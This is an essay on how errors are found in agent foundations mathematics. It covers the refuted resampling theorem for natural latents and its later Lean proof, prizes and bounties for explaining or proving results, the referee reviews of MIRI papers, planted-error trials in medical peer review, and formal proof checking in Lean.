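The bounty proof depended on the resampling theorem. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) first resamples so that one redundancy condition holds exactly. It then finds a latent whose errors can't all be improved at once, and merges values of it that give the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell explained in the comments that the last step doesn't work for every such latent, so the resampling was essential. They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result, which was a conjecture again after October 2025.

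Harwood and Gillen still thought it was true. Two simple deterministic latents are always available. One is a constant, whose only error is the mutual information I(X₁;X₂). The other copies one of the observables, and its only error is the uncertainty that remains about this observable once you know the other. As Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, pointed out, the smallest error available in this way is

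min[I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂), H(X₂|X₁)].

They hoped to finish the proof by showing that every stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of this minimum. A commenter ruled that out with an example of two random 20-bit strings that share their first 10 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are a natural latent with no error, yet all three quantities in the minimum are 10 bits.

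By January 2026, Harwood and Gillen had an almost complete proof for a special case in which both observables are fair coin flips. In that case, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches over observables with two or three values found no higher ratio.

The theorem had been without a proof for about ten months when *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) announced one for all finite observables in August 2026. Lorell had spent about a month using language models to write the proof in the formal language Lean, and didn't write out the argument in prose, calling it unsuitable "for even impolite human company". The proof shows that for any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times its total error.

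Before the proof appeared, a reader had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI. The reader later connected that statement to Lorell's files. The proof also established this version, which makes it unlikely that Lorell had formalised the wrong claim. Others used language models to lower the constant to 698 and then to 96.

Another reader showed that the true constant is at least 1.948, which is higher than both Harwood and Gillen's 1.82 and the 1.838 that kept appearing in Lorell's experiments. Numerical searches had again missed the worst case, though this time by a small amount.

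One reader wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent's mediation error must be no larger than the stochastic one's. Claude Opus 5 gave a counterexample in a comment. Let X₂ be a slightly noisy copy of a fair coin flip X₁, and let the stochastic latent reveal X₁ 1% of the time and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 1% lower than that of a constant latent, so the constant latent no longer qualifies. Among the deterministic latents that do qualify, the one with the smallest redundancy error always copies one of the observables, and its redundancy error is 100 times the stochastic latent's.

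### The September paper and a proof that agreed

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) was published two weeks after the resampling post. Its proofs use rules for manipulating diagrams of dependence and never use resampling, so the refutation did not affect its theorems, but it did weaken the case for the paper's definitions. The paper requires latents to be deterministic. According to its forum version, an earlier paper had used stochastic latents to keep the results general enough to apply to the real world. The larger theorem would have shown that requiring determinism lost little generality, but nobody could rely on it for that between October 2025 and August 2026.

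The paper's Theorem 1 states that if Λ mediates between the observables to within ε₁, and each observable determines another latent Λ′ to within ε₂, then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂.

In other words, Λ almost determines Λ′. In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches. Each batch determines the first median to within about 0.058 bits, so the bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

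A reader wrote another proof of the theorem as an exercise, using information theory instead of diagrams. For two observables, an argument of this kind needs only two lines:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁),

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The mediation error bounds one term on the right and the redundancy errors bound the other two, which gives a bound of ε₁ + 2ε₂. The reader proved the older theorem about stochastic latents in a similar way and reported no mistake in either theorem.

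This is a strictly independent re-derivation, and it is good evidence that Theorem 1 is true. It gives less assurance about the paper's own proof, because it bypasses the rules for diagrams. The task was also much easier than checking the resampling theorem, because every quantity in the two lines refers to the same distribution, so nothing rare can become common.

### The faults by kind

"Original work" means the resampling post, the first proof of the larger theorem and the September paper. "Later work" means the refutation, the repairs and the new proofs. The table leaves out misprints, conjectures and abandoned proposals. It also doesn't count the failed approximation separately from the false theorem it was supposed to prove.

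| Fault | Original work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | 1 | 0 |
| Missing assumption | 0 | 0 |
| Proof gap | 1 | 1 |
| Overstated reading | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear step | 1 | 0 |

The original work has a gap in its proof of the larger theorem because it relies on resampling, although the larger theorem is true. The later work also has a gap, in Gillen's first explanation of the flaw, which Wentworth and Lorell corrected in their reply. The scaling step in the first part of the resampling proof is unclear, and Gillen had questioned it before anyone knew that the resampling theorem was false.

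## Do prizes for explanations reward finding errors?

Gillen and Harwood found the false theorem about natural latents after missing their chance at a $500 bounty. Other sponsors have offered money for explaining agent foundations, proving new theorems in it, or working on it full time. The terms of these offers affect whether people have a reason to look for errors, and which kinds they look for.

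### Infra-Bayesianism as a game

In March 2023, Wentworth offered $500 in *$500 Bounty/Contest* for an accessible explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He suspected that the theory used needlessly abstract mathematics to describe an ordinary game between an agent and an adversary. He wrote a three-paragraph sample, in which the adversary's options form a convex set because the adversary can choose at random between any two of them. In the example with two levers, Murphy, the adversary, can mix failure rates of 0.30 and 0.45 to produce any rate in between.

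Wentworth asked entrants to cover as many of the main definitions and results as they could. But he gave "approximately-zero shits about all the measure theory" and told them to "just state the relevant high-level results" and explain what they meant.

Entrants therefore had little reason to read the proofs. Someone who translated Proposition 12 of the 2020 posts into game theory could have omitted the same assumption about the prior and probably lost nothing in the judging. A careful entrant might have noticed that omission, because the bird with two levers is a counterexample that involves no measure theory. But the known proof gap in the 2020 posts is about measures with negative parts, which is material Wentworth told people to skip.

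An entrant could also win Wentworth's prize by explaining where infra-Bayesianism differs from a two-player zero-sum game. Such an explanation would have exposed a mistake in his summary, though not in Appel and Kosoy's theorems. One commenter recalled Kosoy saying that the game-theoretic view basically works.

Other readers added $200, $500, $200 and $80, which brought the pool to $1,480. The reader who gave $80 had first offered $50, then raised it to what they would usually pay for an excellent mathematical distillation. Wentworth warned that his own $500 probably wouldn't cover the effort. He would use his "highly-subjective judgement" to divide the money, and he entered his sample as a competitor so that nobody would be paid for a submission that added nothing to it.

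No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. In May he gave 75% of the money, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction with no mathematics. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, but said the main thing missing was a connection between the concepts and the mathematics. Matolcsi had published his critical review of the theory in February, before the contest opened, so the prize didn't reward that review. The 28-page redistillation, which contained a lot of mathematics, came out three months after the deadline.

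### A contest for students

In 2022, EA UC Berkeley ran a larger contest on AI alignment in general. This student group is part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *Calling for Student Submissions* invited university students to pick a confusing text, explain it more clearly, and add a new example or application. The contest offered $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, and up to fifteen smaller prizes. The organiser mainly wanted to interest students in alignment and find talented ones, and said the contest would "potentially" produce useful distillations.

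The requirement to add an example could have helped to find errors, since a new example sometimes turns out to be a counterexample. The announced criteria also included "rigor of work", along with depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. The organiser's later description of the judges' rubric left out rigour. Judges could add any number of points for an unusual strength that the rubric missed, so a student who found a false theorem might have done well, although nothing in the call suggested looking for one.

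After removing duplicates, the organiser had 48 entries. Each went to two of the five judges, all of whom worked in alignment. To allow for strict and generous judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, then ranked the entries and added the two ranks. Seventeen entries won about $9,000 in total.

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first place for explaining Wentworth's post on selection theorems, which sets out a research programme about the kinds of agents that evolution or training tends to produce. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second for explaining a paper on adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. Selection theorems belong to agent foundations, but neither entry was about infra-Bayesianism, logical induction or natural latents. The list of suggested texts didn't include infra-Bayesianism either, though a commenter proposed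 adding it.

Another commenter worried that a distillation could look good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would catch. The organiser replied that at least one judge would probably be a full-time alignment researcher. A third person guessed that perhaps 2 in 100 distillations with major mistakes or confusing explanations would win a small prize. They also thought that someone with about 40 hours of reading could judge understanding and rigour reasonably well.

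That seems optimistic for a formal theory. Kosoy commented on a draft of Gelb's proofs, and one of them still had a gap. The judges also had little time. The organiser estimated that other people spent about 70 hours on the contest, including advertising, fundraising and scoring. The judges had 96 readings to do, so they can have spent at most about 45 minutes on each, whereas Gillen and Harwood needed about 20 hours to find one false step.

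The organiser thought the contest was worthwhile if it led a few more people into AI safety careers. A couple of newcomers had since joined the Berkeley group's summer reading groups or attended its social events. Wentworth, whose call for more distillers had inspired the contest, thought the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers. The organiser also found the entries helpful as someone who hadn't studied computer science, but didn't report whether anyone had checked their accuracy against the originals.

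### Hiring someone to explain the theory

Demski tried a different approach in March 2022, advertising a job explaining infra-Bayesianism. He had talked to several people who gave up on the existing posts. Even after working carefully through the first three himself, he wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas in his own research. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to a chat server for category theorists, warning that it wasn't about category theory.

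The successful applicant would have to understand the mathematics fully, including topology, functional analysis and measure theory. The likely tasks were to re-explain the theory from the ground up, help with a textbook and exercises, and edit new posts. Demski didn't mention checking proofs, but someone who writes exercises has to solve them, and a textbook has to state every condition its theorems need.

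A mathematician who had also given up on the posts said the pay would matter to people who weren't sure the theory was worth their time. Another commenter suggested a bounty instead, since one seemed to have worked for ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. That competition received 197 entries and paid 32 winners a total of $274,000.

The objection was that bounties suit small, varied contributions such as those proposals. One person said they probably wouldn't take on a long, difficult project for the chance of a prize, especially if the winner depended on subjective judgement. A commenter proposed a compromise: split the work into pieces that take a couple of weeks, offer bounties for those, and then hire whoever did them well. The commenter thought several hundred hours of work might cost $50,000 to $100,000. The 2023 contest's prize pool was about 3% of the lower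 figure.

Having to apply for a job can also deter people. One reader refused to fill in the form but would have studied the theory independently, and looked for good examples, for perhaps £2,000 a month. Someone else got the job and produced explanations.

In the discussion under the advertisement, one of the theory's authors also corrected a mistake for free. Asked what the theory was about, Demski had said that earlier work on sets of probability distributions had no good rule for updating on evidence, and that infra-Bayesianism needed one to get its learning guarantees. The author replied that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published the correct rule in 1993, and doubted that the guarantees required it. The author thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice, and that the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. Demski understood the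 theory better than most readers, and a contest judge could easily have accepted both of his statements.

### Fifty thousand dollars for a new theorem

In September 2022, Kosoy announced a much larger prize on behalf of ALTER, an Israeli organisation that supported her research. It offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to her research agenda by October 2023. The topics included infra-Bayesian logic, physicalism and learning in environments with traps.

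An entry needed a new theorem that was hard to prove, or an unexpected new definition with many natural properties. Kosoy's examples of sufficient results included the main theorem of *Forecasting using incomplete models*, her 2017 paper about gamblers betting against a forecaster. Each judge would give a finalist 0 to 4 points, for a maximum total of 16, and ALTER would pay only if somebody reached 12.

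These rules would exclude most corrections, because a counterexample is often easy to verify once somebody has found it. The one that refuted the resampling theorem fits in a four-row table. The one that showed "and" to be discontinuous in infra-Bayesian logic is even simpler, consisting of two numbers on either side of 0.5. To compete, someone who found an error would have had to build a difficult theorem on it.

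ALTER received one submission and judged it insufficient. Kosoy offered the prize mainly to find researchers who could work with little guidance, and she didn't promise entrants any mentorship. The money was therefore unlikely to help someone who couldn't yet follow the theory, the problem Demski had described six months earlier.

### Paying for proofs and counterexamples

The closest thing to a reward for finding errors in agent foundations is a pair of bounties from Wentworth and Lorell. The first was the $500 bounty for showing that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. If the stochastic latent had error ε, a bound of 2ε or 3ε on the deterministic latent's error would be enough. They said they might also pay part of the $500 for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything resembling the conjecture.

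One reader proposed a pair of noisy bits, A and B, for which every deterministic latent they had tried had an error above 5ε. Someone replied to question the claim that the stochastic latent made the two bits independent, which was a mistake left over from an earlier version of the example. The reader then wrote new code and confirmed the factor of 5, but soon found another deterministic latent, "A and B are both 1", with an error of only about 2.5ε, which is within what Wentworth and Lorell had said they would accept. The reader thought a search could easily find other examples above 5ε, but hadn't ruled out better latents for those.

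An entrant also corrected advice from the sponsors' side. An early reply had warned against building the latent directly from the observables, because the resulting zero probabilities would make the errors enormous. The entrant answered that the zeros cancel out, and the sponsor later agreed.

Wentworth and Lorell closed the bounty on 22 August 2025, the day after they posted the resampling theorem, and jokingly awarded themselves a $500 bonus. They withdrew the announcement when the proof failed. The counterexample to their theorem might not have earned anything even if the bounty had been open, because it refuted only a step in their proof and not the conjecture, which Lorell's Lean proof showed to be true a year later.

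The second bounty was about redunds. A redund is a variable for which either observable alone gives as much information as both together. Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a proof that there is always one redund that contains nearly all the information in any other. They also offered to share the money among people who posted major intermediate steps.

A commenter sketched a counterexample with 1,000 independent pairs of variables, where each pair shares a bit that can't be separated from 0.01 bits of noise. If the permitted error is 0.01, each shared bit is an acceptable redund by itself. But a variable containing all of them would have an error of about 10, and the terms allow only a few hundredths. The commenter didn't prove that the noise is inseparable. They expected the proof to be tedious and the result not very exciting, so they gave it a low priority. The bounty didn't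 give them much reason to finish, because it offered only a discretionary part payment for counterexamples.

An earlier $500 problem was about functions that can be identified from incomplete data. One entrant solved a limiting case and was told that the answer deserved at least part of the prize. Another posted a failed argument and explained where it went wrong. Failed attempts usually stay private, so a bounty thread can add to the public record even when nobody wins.

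### Which faults would have earned money?

The table shows how the terms of each prize would apply to each of the five kinds of fault if someone found that fault in an existing theory and reported it.

| Fault | Infra-Bayesianism contest | Student contest | ALTER prize | Natural latents bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False theorem | Only if it changed the high-level picture | Possibly, as a sign of understanding | Only with a difficult new theorem | Part payment for refuting the conjecture on offer |
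| Missing assumption | Only if it changed the high-level picture | Possibly, as a sign of understanding | Only with a difficult new theorem | Only if the conjecture needed it |
| Proof gap | Unlikely | Possibly, as a sign of understanding | Only if a difficult theorem filled it | Only if filling it proved the conjecture |
| Overstated reading | Yes, if it concerned the comparison with games | Possibly, as a sign of understanding | No | No |
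| Unclear step | Yes, for explaining it | Yes, for explaining it | No | No |

The two explanation contests mostly rewarded clarity, and neither required entrants to list where they had departed from the original, though such a rule would have been easy to add. Matolcsi and Gelb had both repaired Proposition 12 without saying so, and a contest entrant could have done the same without the judges noticing.

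Several of the people who found substantial faults were paid for their time or had a place on a programme, and didn't have to win a prize. Matolcsi wrote his review at the end of a fellowship, and the project that found the discontinuous pullback was part of SERI MATS. Harwood and Gillen acknowledge funding for Harwood's work from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. That funding didn't depend on whether the conjecture turned out to be true, so they could spend several days confirming that a published proof was wrong.

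## How many errors do referees catch?

None of those prizes paid anyone simply to check a proof, but journals and conferences expect referees to do some checking. Referees have now read some work on logical induction and infra-Bayesianism, though they mostly haven't read the texts in which explainers found mistakes.

### What referees have read

Garrabrant and colleagues released their full account of logical induction as a preprint. The refereed version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, is much shorter, at fifteen pages. It includes the criterion and the main theorems but omits most of the proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented the work at TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge (MIRI, 2017). The two small gaps in the preprint's existence proof were still there in December 2020, more than three years after the conference.

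Infra-Bayesian papers went through peer review later. Kosoy studied bandits with credal sets in her master's thesis, which she announced in *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*. The Journal of Machine Learning Research published an abridged version of the thesis in 2025. The Conference on Learning Theory accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper on robust decision making in 2025 and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* in 2026.

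| Refereed work | Venue | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Logical induction, short version | TARK 2017 | 15 |
| Bandits with credal sets | JMLR 2025 | 75 |
| Robust decision making | COLT 2025 | 83 |
| Ambiguous online learning | COLT 2026 | 38 |

The infra-Bayesian papers in this table use simpler objects than the 2020 posts. Two of them need only credal sets, without the remembered amounts. Kosoy's thesis announcement lists extension to the more general objects as an open question.

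The 2025 preprint *Ambiguous Online Learning* drops probabilities. A hypothesis about a car gives the set of positions the car could be in next, whatever the driver does. The learner also predicts a set, which is correct if it contains the car's actual position and no position that the true hypothesis rules out. None of these papers required a referee to check the long proofs about updating in the 2020 posts, and none covers infra-Bayesian physicalism or the attempted logic.

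Even a referee who receives a complete proof may not read all of it. COLT's calls for papers say that reviewers will judge a submission mainly by its main text, which can be about a dozen pages long, while the remaining proofs go in an appendix. The announcement of the 2025 paper *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* said that readers who didn't care about the examples could stop on page 11, and the published version has 83 pages.

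The JMLR paper went through a longer process. The journal received it in November 2024, Kosoy revised it in April 2025, and it appeared in July. Kosoy thanks her spouse, Marcus Ogren, and Appel for reading drafts and finding errors. She doesn't mention any errors that referees found, but authors often leave them out.

At least two small slips survived. The definition of regret uses the symbol P_K for a set of adversary strategies that the paper has just called P_H. The outline of the main proof also gives the wrong bound on the regret over τ rounds with one arm. It gives half of τ times the distance between the average outcome and the outcomes the learner's hypothesis allows, but the lemma meant to prove this correctly gives a bound twice as large. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and in one round the learner expects 1 from an arm and gets −1, while another arm would have guaranteed 1.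 The distance and the regret are both 2, but the outline's bound is 1. A factor of two doesn't affect how fast regret grows, so the theorem's main conclusion still holds.

None of the published versions includes its referees' reports, so outsiders can't tell what the referees questioned. The reports from a much earlier review of related work are public.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It found the institute's work hard to assess, so it asked for papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff. MIRI sent five:

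- a paper on reflection, which is how a formal system can reason about its own proofs, with a working implementation;
- an unpublished draft by Kosoy on optimal predictors;
- *Inductive Coherence*, on assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, on predicting the results of ever longer computations;
- the result on logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up.

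Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) review each of the first four papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Each paper was supposed to get two outside reviews, except the one on reflection, which got one because qualified people were so hard to find. That makes seven outside reviews for eight reviewers, so perhaps two of them worked together.

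Logical induction, the most important of the five for later work, got no outside review. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, saw a presentation and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand whether MIRI's research agenda was relevant to AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews and the questions the reviewers answered. Outside reviewers were asked what the conclusions would add "if correct", whether the paper addressed its questions in a logically defensible way, how long someone else would need to derive similar results, how significant those results were, and whether the paper was clear. They were not directly asked to check each proof. On the advisers' form,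 comments on technical quality were optional, and the section on significance was marked as the most important.

The reviewers' answers reflect these priorities. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* left the questions on technical quality blank and wrote elsewhere that the theorems "seem correct". The other thought the argument defensible but couldn't judge how hard it had been. The reviewer of the paper on reflection praised it but noted that it didn't seem to include a program for checking proofs inside the system, which its proposed applications would need. Only one of the nine reviews identified specific proof steps that did not follow.

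### Three opinions of the same proof

That review was of the paper on unbounded delays, in which a learner can consult several forecasters but finds out the right answers later and later. The main theorem assumes that one forecaster is Bayes-optimal, meaning that nobody could expect to do better given the observations so far. It concludes that the difference between the learner's loss and that forecaster's loss tends to zero.

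The reviewer found three problems in a lemma that the theorem depends on.

1. The proof treats certain observations as if they revealed only the past, but they seemed to reveal how long a sequence would continue as well. Suppose someone flips a fair coin until the first tails. Anyone who learns that there was a third flip knows that the first two were heads, so the flips no longer look fair.
2. The proof applies a probability bound for a fixed number to a number that depends on the outcome. The fifth roll of a die is a six with probability 1/6, but "the first roll that comes up six" is certainly a six.
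3. The proof assumes without argument that a sequence of variables is a Markov chain.

The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort and suggested fixing the second problem by proving the bound separately for every fixed number.

Soares, the institute's executive director, admitted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor had posted clarifications confirming that the observations revealed only the past and that the variables formed a Markov chain, and the institute had updated the preprint. By this account, the first problem was only an unclear step and the third was a missing argument for a true claim. Soares doesn't mention the second problem, which is a real gap in the proof.

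The other two people whose reviews of this paper are public read the same proof and reported none of these problems. They and the first reviewer also disagreed about most other things:

| | Outside reviewer who found the gaps | Other outside reviewer | Technical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Could not establish that the results were valid | Not convinced that every argument was rigorous | Reasonable technical quality |
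| Earlier work | Cited several papers on delays, some of them missing from the references | Knew of no other paper on unbounded delays | Thought the result close to known facts |
| Time to reproduce | A couple of weeks for an expert, a month or two with a correct proof | A day or two for a good graduate student | Not very difficult |

The adviser included their reading notes, in which they wrote that they couldn't see how the paper's first theorem could be true, and guessed at a reason why it might be. They then stopped taking notes and read the rest. The review doesn't mention the difficulty. Like Weber's mathematicians, who accepted some claims after checking only an example, the adviser accepted a plausible reason in place of a proof.

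The outside reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the paper didn't use a standard algorithm that gives more weight to forecasters with smaller past losses. Soares answered that the paper included an example designed to make that algorithm fail. Suppose the answers come in runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rounds. The answers within a run are all 0 or all 1, depending on a single fair coin flip, and the learner sees none of them until the run is over. The loss is the squared error, so always predicting ½ loses ¼ per round, which is the lowest expected loss possible.

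If the run of 1,000 is all ones, then by the end of it a forecaster that always predicts 1 has lost at most 111, while the one that predicts ½ has lost about 278. The standard algorithm therefore follows the first forecaster into the next run, where its expected loss is ½ per round, twice as much as necessary. The question was reasonable, but the answer was already in the paper, so this was another unclear step.

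The same example shows why the other outside reviewer objected to the paper's discussion of regret. Measured in hindsight, always predicting ½ has a regret of at least 167 after the run of ones. The reviewer pointed out that regret in random environments is normally based on expected losses. By that measure, always predicting ½ does well, since always predicting 1 would lose about 556 on average over the same rounds. Soares agreed with nearly everything in this review.

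### Did the results matter?

Reviewers commented much more on the papers' importance than on their correctness. One noted that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time, and that its users couldn't tell how close its current estimate was to the final one. A technical adviser objected that the theorems described what a system would eventually do with unlimited time, whereas safety depends on what it does in a limited time. Matolcsi later made a similar complaint about infra-Bayesian guarantees, which hold only in the limit.

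Besides the proof gap, the review caught overstatements in how MIRI had described its results on its website. One reviewer questioned whether the theorem about delays supported the claim that the algorithm finds the right probabilities for every predictable subsequence. Soares replied that the algorithm had to have access to a Bayes-optimal predictor for the subsequence, a strong assumption that the claim on the website didn't spell out. Another reviewer disputed a sentence by Soares, which said that the axioms of probability force every provable or disprovable statement to have probability 0 or 1. That follows only if the probabilities also respect the logical relations between statements. Soares called the objection a good point.

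Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, except for the paper on reflection. It compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also doubted, with less confidence, that the research would do much to reduce risks from AI. It had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead.

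Soares accepted that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was compelling by itself. MIRI had predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without longer discussions. Soares thought the interesting part was how the two papers' methods conflicted. One respected logical relations between sentences, the other learned statistical patterns, and their simplest versions could not be combined. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The reviewers may have judged each paper fairly and still missed its value as a step towards a better result, but this doesn't excuse the gaps in the proof.

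### Trials with planted errors

Nobody knows how many mistakes the MIRI papers contained, so the reviews don't give a detection rate. Medical journals have measured one by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many their reviewers report.

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses in design, analysis or interpretation to a paper that the British Medical Journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a review. On average, a reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed this average.

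Schroter and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the same journal. Some attended a workshop, others received training materials to study alone, and a control group got neither. The researchers sent the reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Training had only a small effect.

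| Manuscript | Major errors planted | Mean number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 trial | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 2008 trial, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| 2008 trial, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| 2008 trial, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

The 1998 trial didn't divide its eight weaknesses into major and minor ones, so its row covers all of them.

A journal usually sends a paper to more than one reviewer. If each reviewer independently finds a given error with probability 0.3, two reviewers will find 51% of the errors and three will find 66%. But some errors are much easier to find than others. In the 2008 trial, more than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed the biased randomisation, the error they found most often.

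Suppose instead that half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each easy error and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. The average is still 30%, but two reviewers would find only 45% of the errors and three would find 53%. Ten would find only 70%, because, as with capture-recapture, they would keep finding the same easy errors.

It is hard to know what these trials imply about proofs. A medical reviewer can work through familiar questions, such as whether the randomisation was fair and whether enough patients stayed in the trial, but a referee has no such list for finding the step where a new proof fails. A mathematics referee may also spend far longer on a paper, and can test a theorem on small examples without reading its proof.

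The medical rates of 25% to 33% also can't simply be applied to mathematics because of how reviewers are scored. A medical reviewer who has found one serious flaw may recommend rejection without listing the others, which are then counted as missed. One fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof, so finding one error in nine could be as useful as finding all nine. There seems to be no comparable trial in which journal referees received research proofs with planted errors.

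### Refereed mathematics

Without such trials, the evidence about mathematics comes mostly from individual mathematicians' accounts. Melvyn Nathanson, a number theorist, wrote in *Desperately Seeking Mathematical Truth* (2008) that he thought most papers in most refereed journals aren't properly refereed. He described referees who read the introduction and the statements of the results, glance at the proofs, and recommend publication if everything seems all right. He added that some referees do check proofs line by line. His account fits Weber and colleagues' surveys, in which many mathematicians said that a journal or a trusted author's name could convince them.

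In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport mentioned anecdotal evidence that as many as a third of published mathematical papers contain mistakes, including false theorems. Counting printed corrections would miss the errors that nobody has found and reported.

Sometimes referees do try to check everything. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. He submitted the proof, which relied on long computer calculations, to the Annals of Mathematics. The journal assigned twelve referees, who worked on it for years. Robert MacPherson, an editor at the journal, then told Hales that the referees had not been able to certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the paper anyway in 2005. This was an exceptional effort for a famous problem, and few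 editors could find twelve people to read the proof posts from 2020.

The right expertise can be as scarce as time. The outside reviewer of MIRI's paper on reflection estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. A journal that wanted two referees from that group might have to ask people who had worked with the authors.

### Journals for alignment research

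Many alignment papers are never refereed. A commenter under *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* observed that some authors avoid formal publication or fail at it because they lack the right guidance, and thought their work was often worse without the feedback.

The *Proceedings of ILIAD*, attached to a conference on theoretical alignment research, tries to make refereeing easier for such work. It invited submissions for a second issue in 2025. It pays reviewers and has them write an abstract for each paper they review. This should help to expose overstated readings, because reviewers have to say in their own words what the paper proves, but they don't have to rewrite a proof. The organisers don't seem to have published a count of the errors reviewers found.

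### Has anyone compared referees with explainers?

Nobody appears to have given the same text to referees and to people writing a new explanation, then counted the errors each group found. People explaining infra-Bayesianism checked proofs in the 2020 posts, but JMLR and COLT reviewed different proofs. Readers refuted the resampling theorem before any journal could have finished reviewing it. Someone could still run the comparison, for example by giving the theorem's original post to referees who haven't heard of the counterexample.

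The closest evidence is a pair of stories in which retelling a proof exposed an error that reading had missed. The Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described one of them in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). Several groups had studied one of his papers in seminars since 1993 and used it in their work without noticing anything wrong. He lectured on the subject in 1999 and 2000, and Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of an important lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He found a weaker one that was enough for his purposes. The seminars had retold the argument too, so retelling helped only when somebody checked every step.

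For an introductory class, Lamport once expanded a half-page proof from John Kelley's standard topology textbook, and had written five pages before he realised the proof was wrong. About twenty years later, he wanted an example of a convincing but incorrect proof and went back to the book. He read the same proof again and again and could find nothing wrong. When he began writing it out step by step, he found the error within minutes.

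## What do computer proof checkers and AI reviewers catch?

Lamport found the error in Kelley's proof only when he began writing out every step. A proof checker such as Lean forces people to do this, because it rejects any proof with a step missing. In Lean, the theorem that 3 divides n whenever it divides n² looks like this:

```
theorem three_divides (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n ^ 2) : 3 ∣ n :=
  Nat.prime_three.dvd_of_dvd_pow h
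```

In the first line, n is a whole number, h is the assumption that 3 divides n², and the conclusion is that 3 divides n. The second line proves this by combining the fact that 3 is prime with a library theorem that a prime dividing a power of n also divides n. The argument that Weber showed to mathematicians left out the fact about primes, but a Lean proof has to include it. The same proof would fail for 4 because it would require a proof that 4 is prime.

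People usually write longer proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in routine steps. A tactic may have bugs, but a small program called the kernel checks everything it produces. According to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, tens of thousands of lines of Lean's other code could contain bugs without causing Lean to accept a false theorem. The lecture also puts Lean's main library at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in 2026, so most projects can build on existing work.

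### A theorem about the wrong number

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A problem from the 2017 Putnam competition is about a function f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, where every coefficient is 0 or 1 and f(2/3) = 3/2. The task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. One collection of formal problems wrote this conclusion as

```
Irrational (f 1/2)
```

Lean interprets `f 1/2` as f(1) divided by 2. Infinitely many of the coefficients must be 1, since otherwise f(2/3) would be a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3. The sum for f(1) therefore diverges, and Lean gives divergent sums the value 0 by convention. So `f 1/2` equals 0, and the formal statement amounts to the claim that 0 is irrational.

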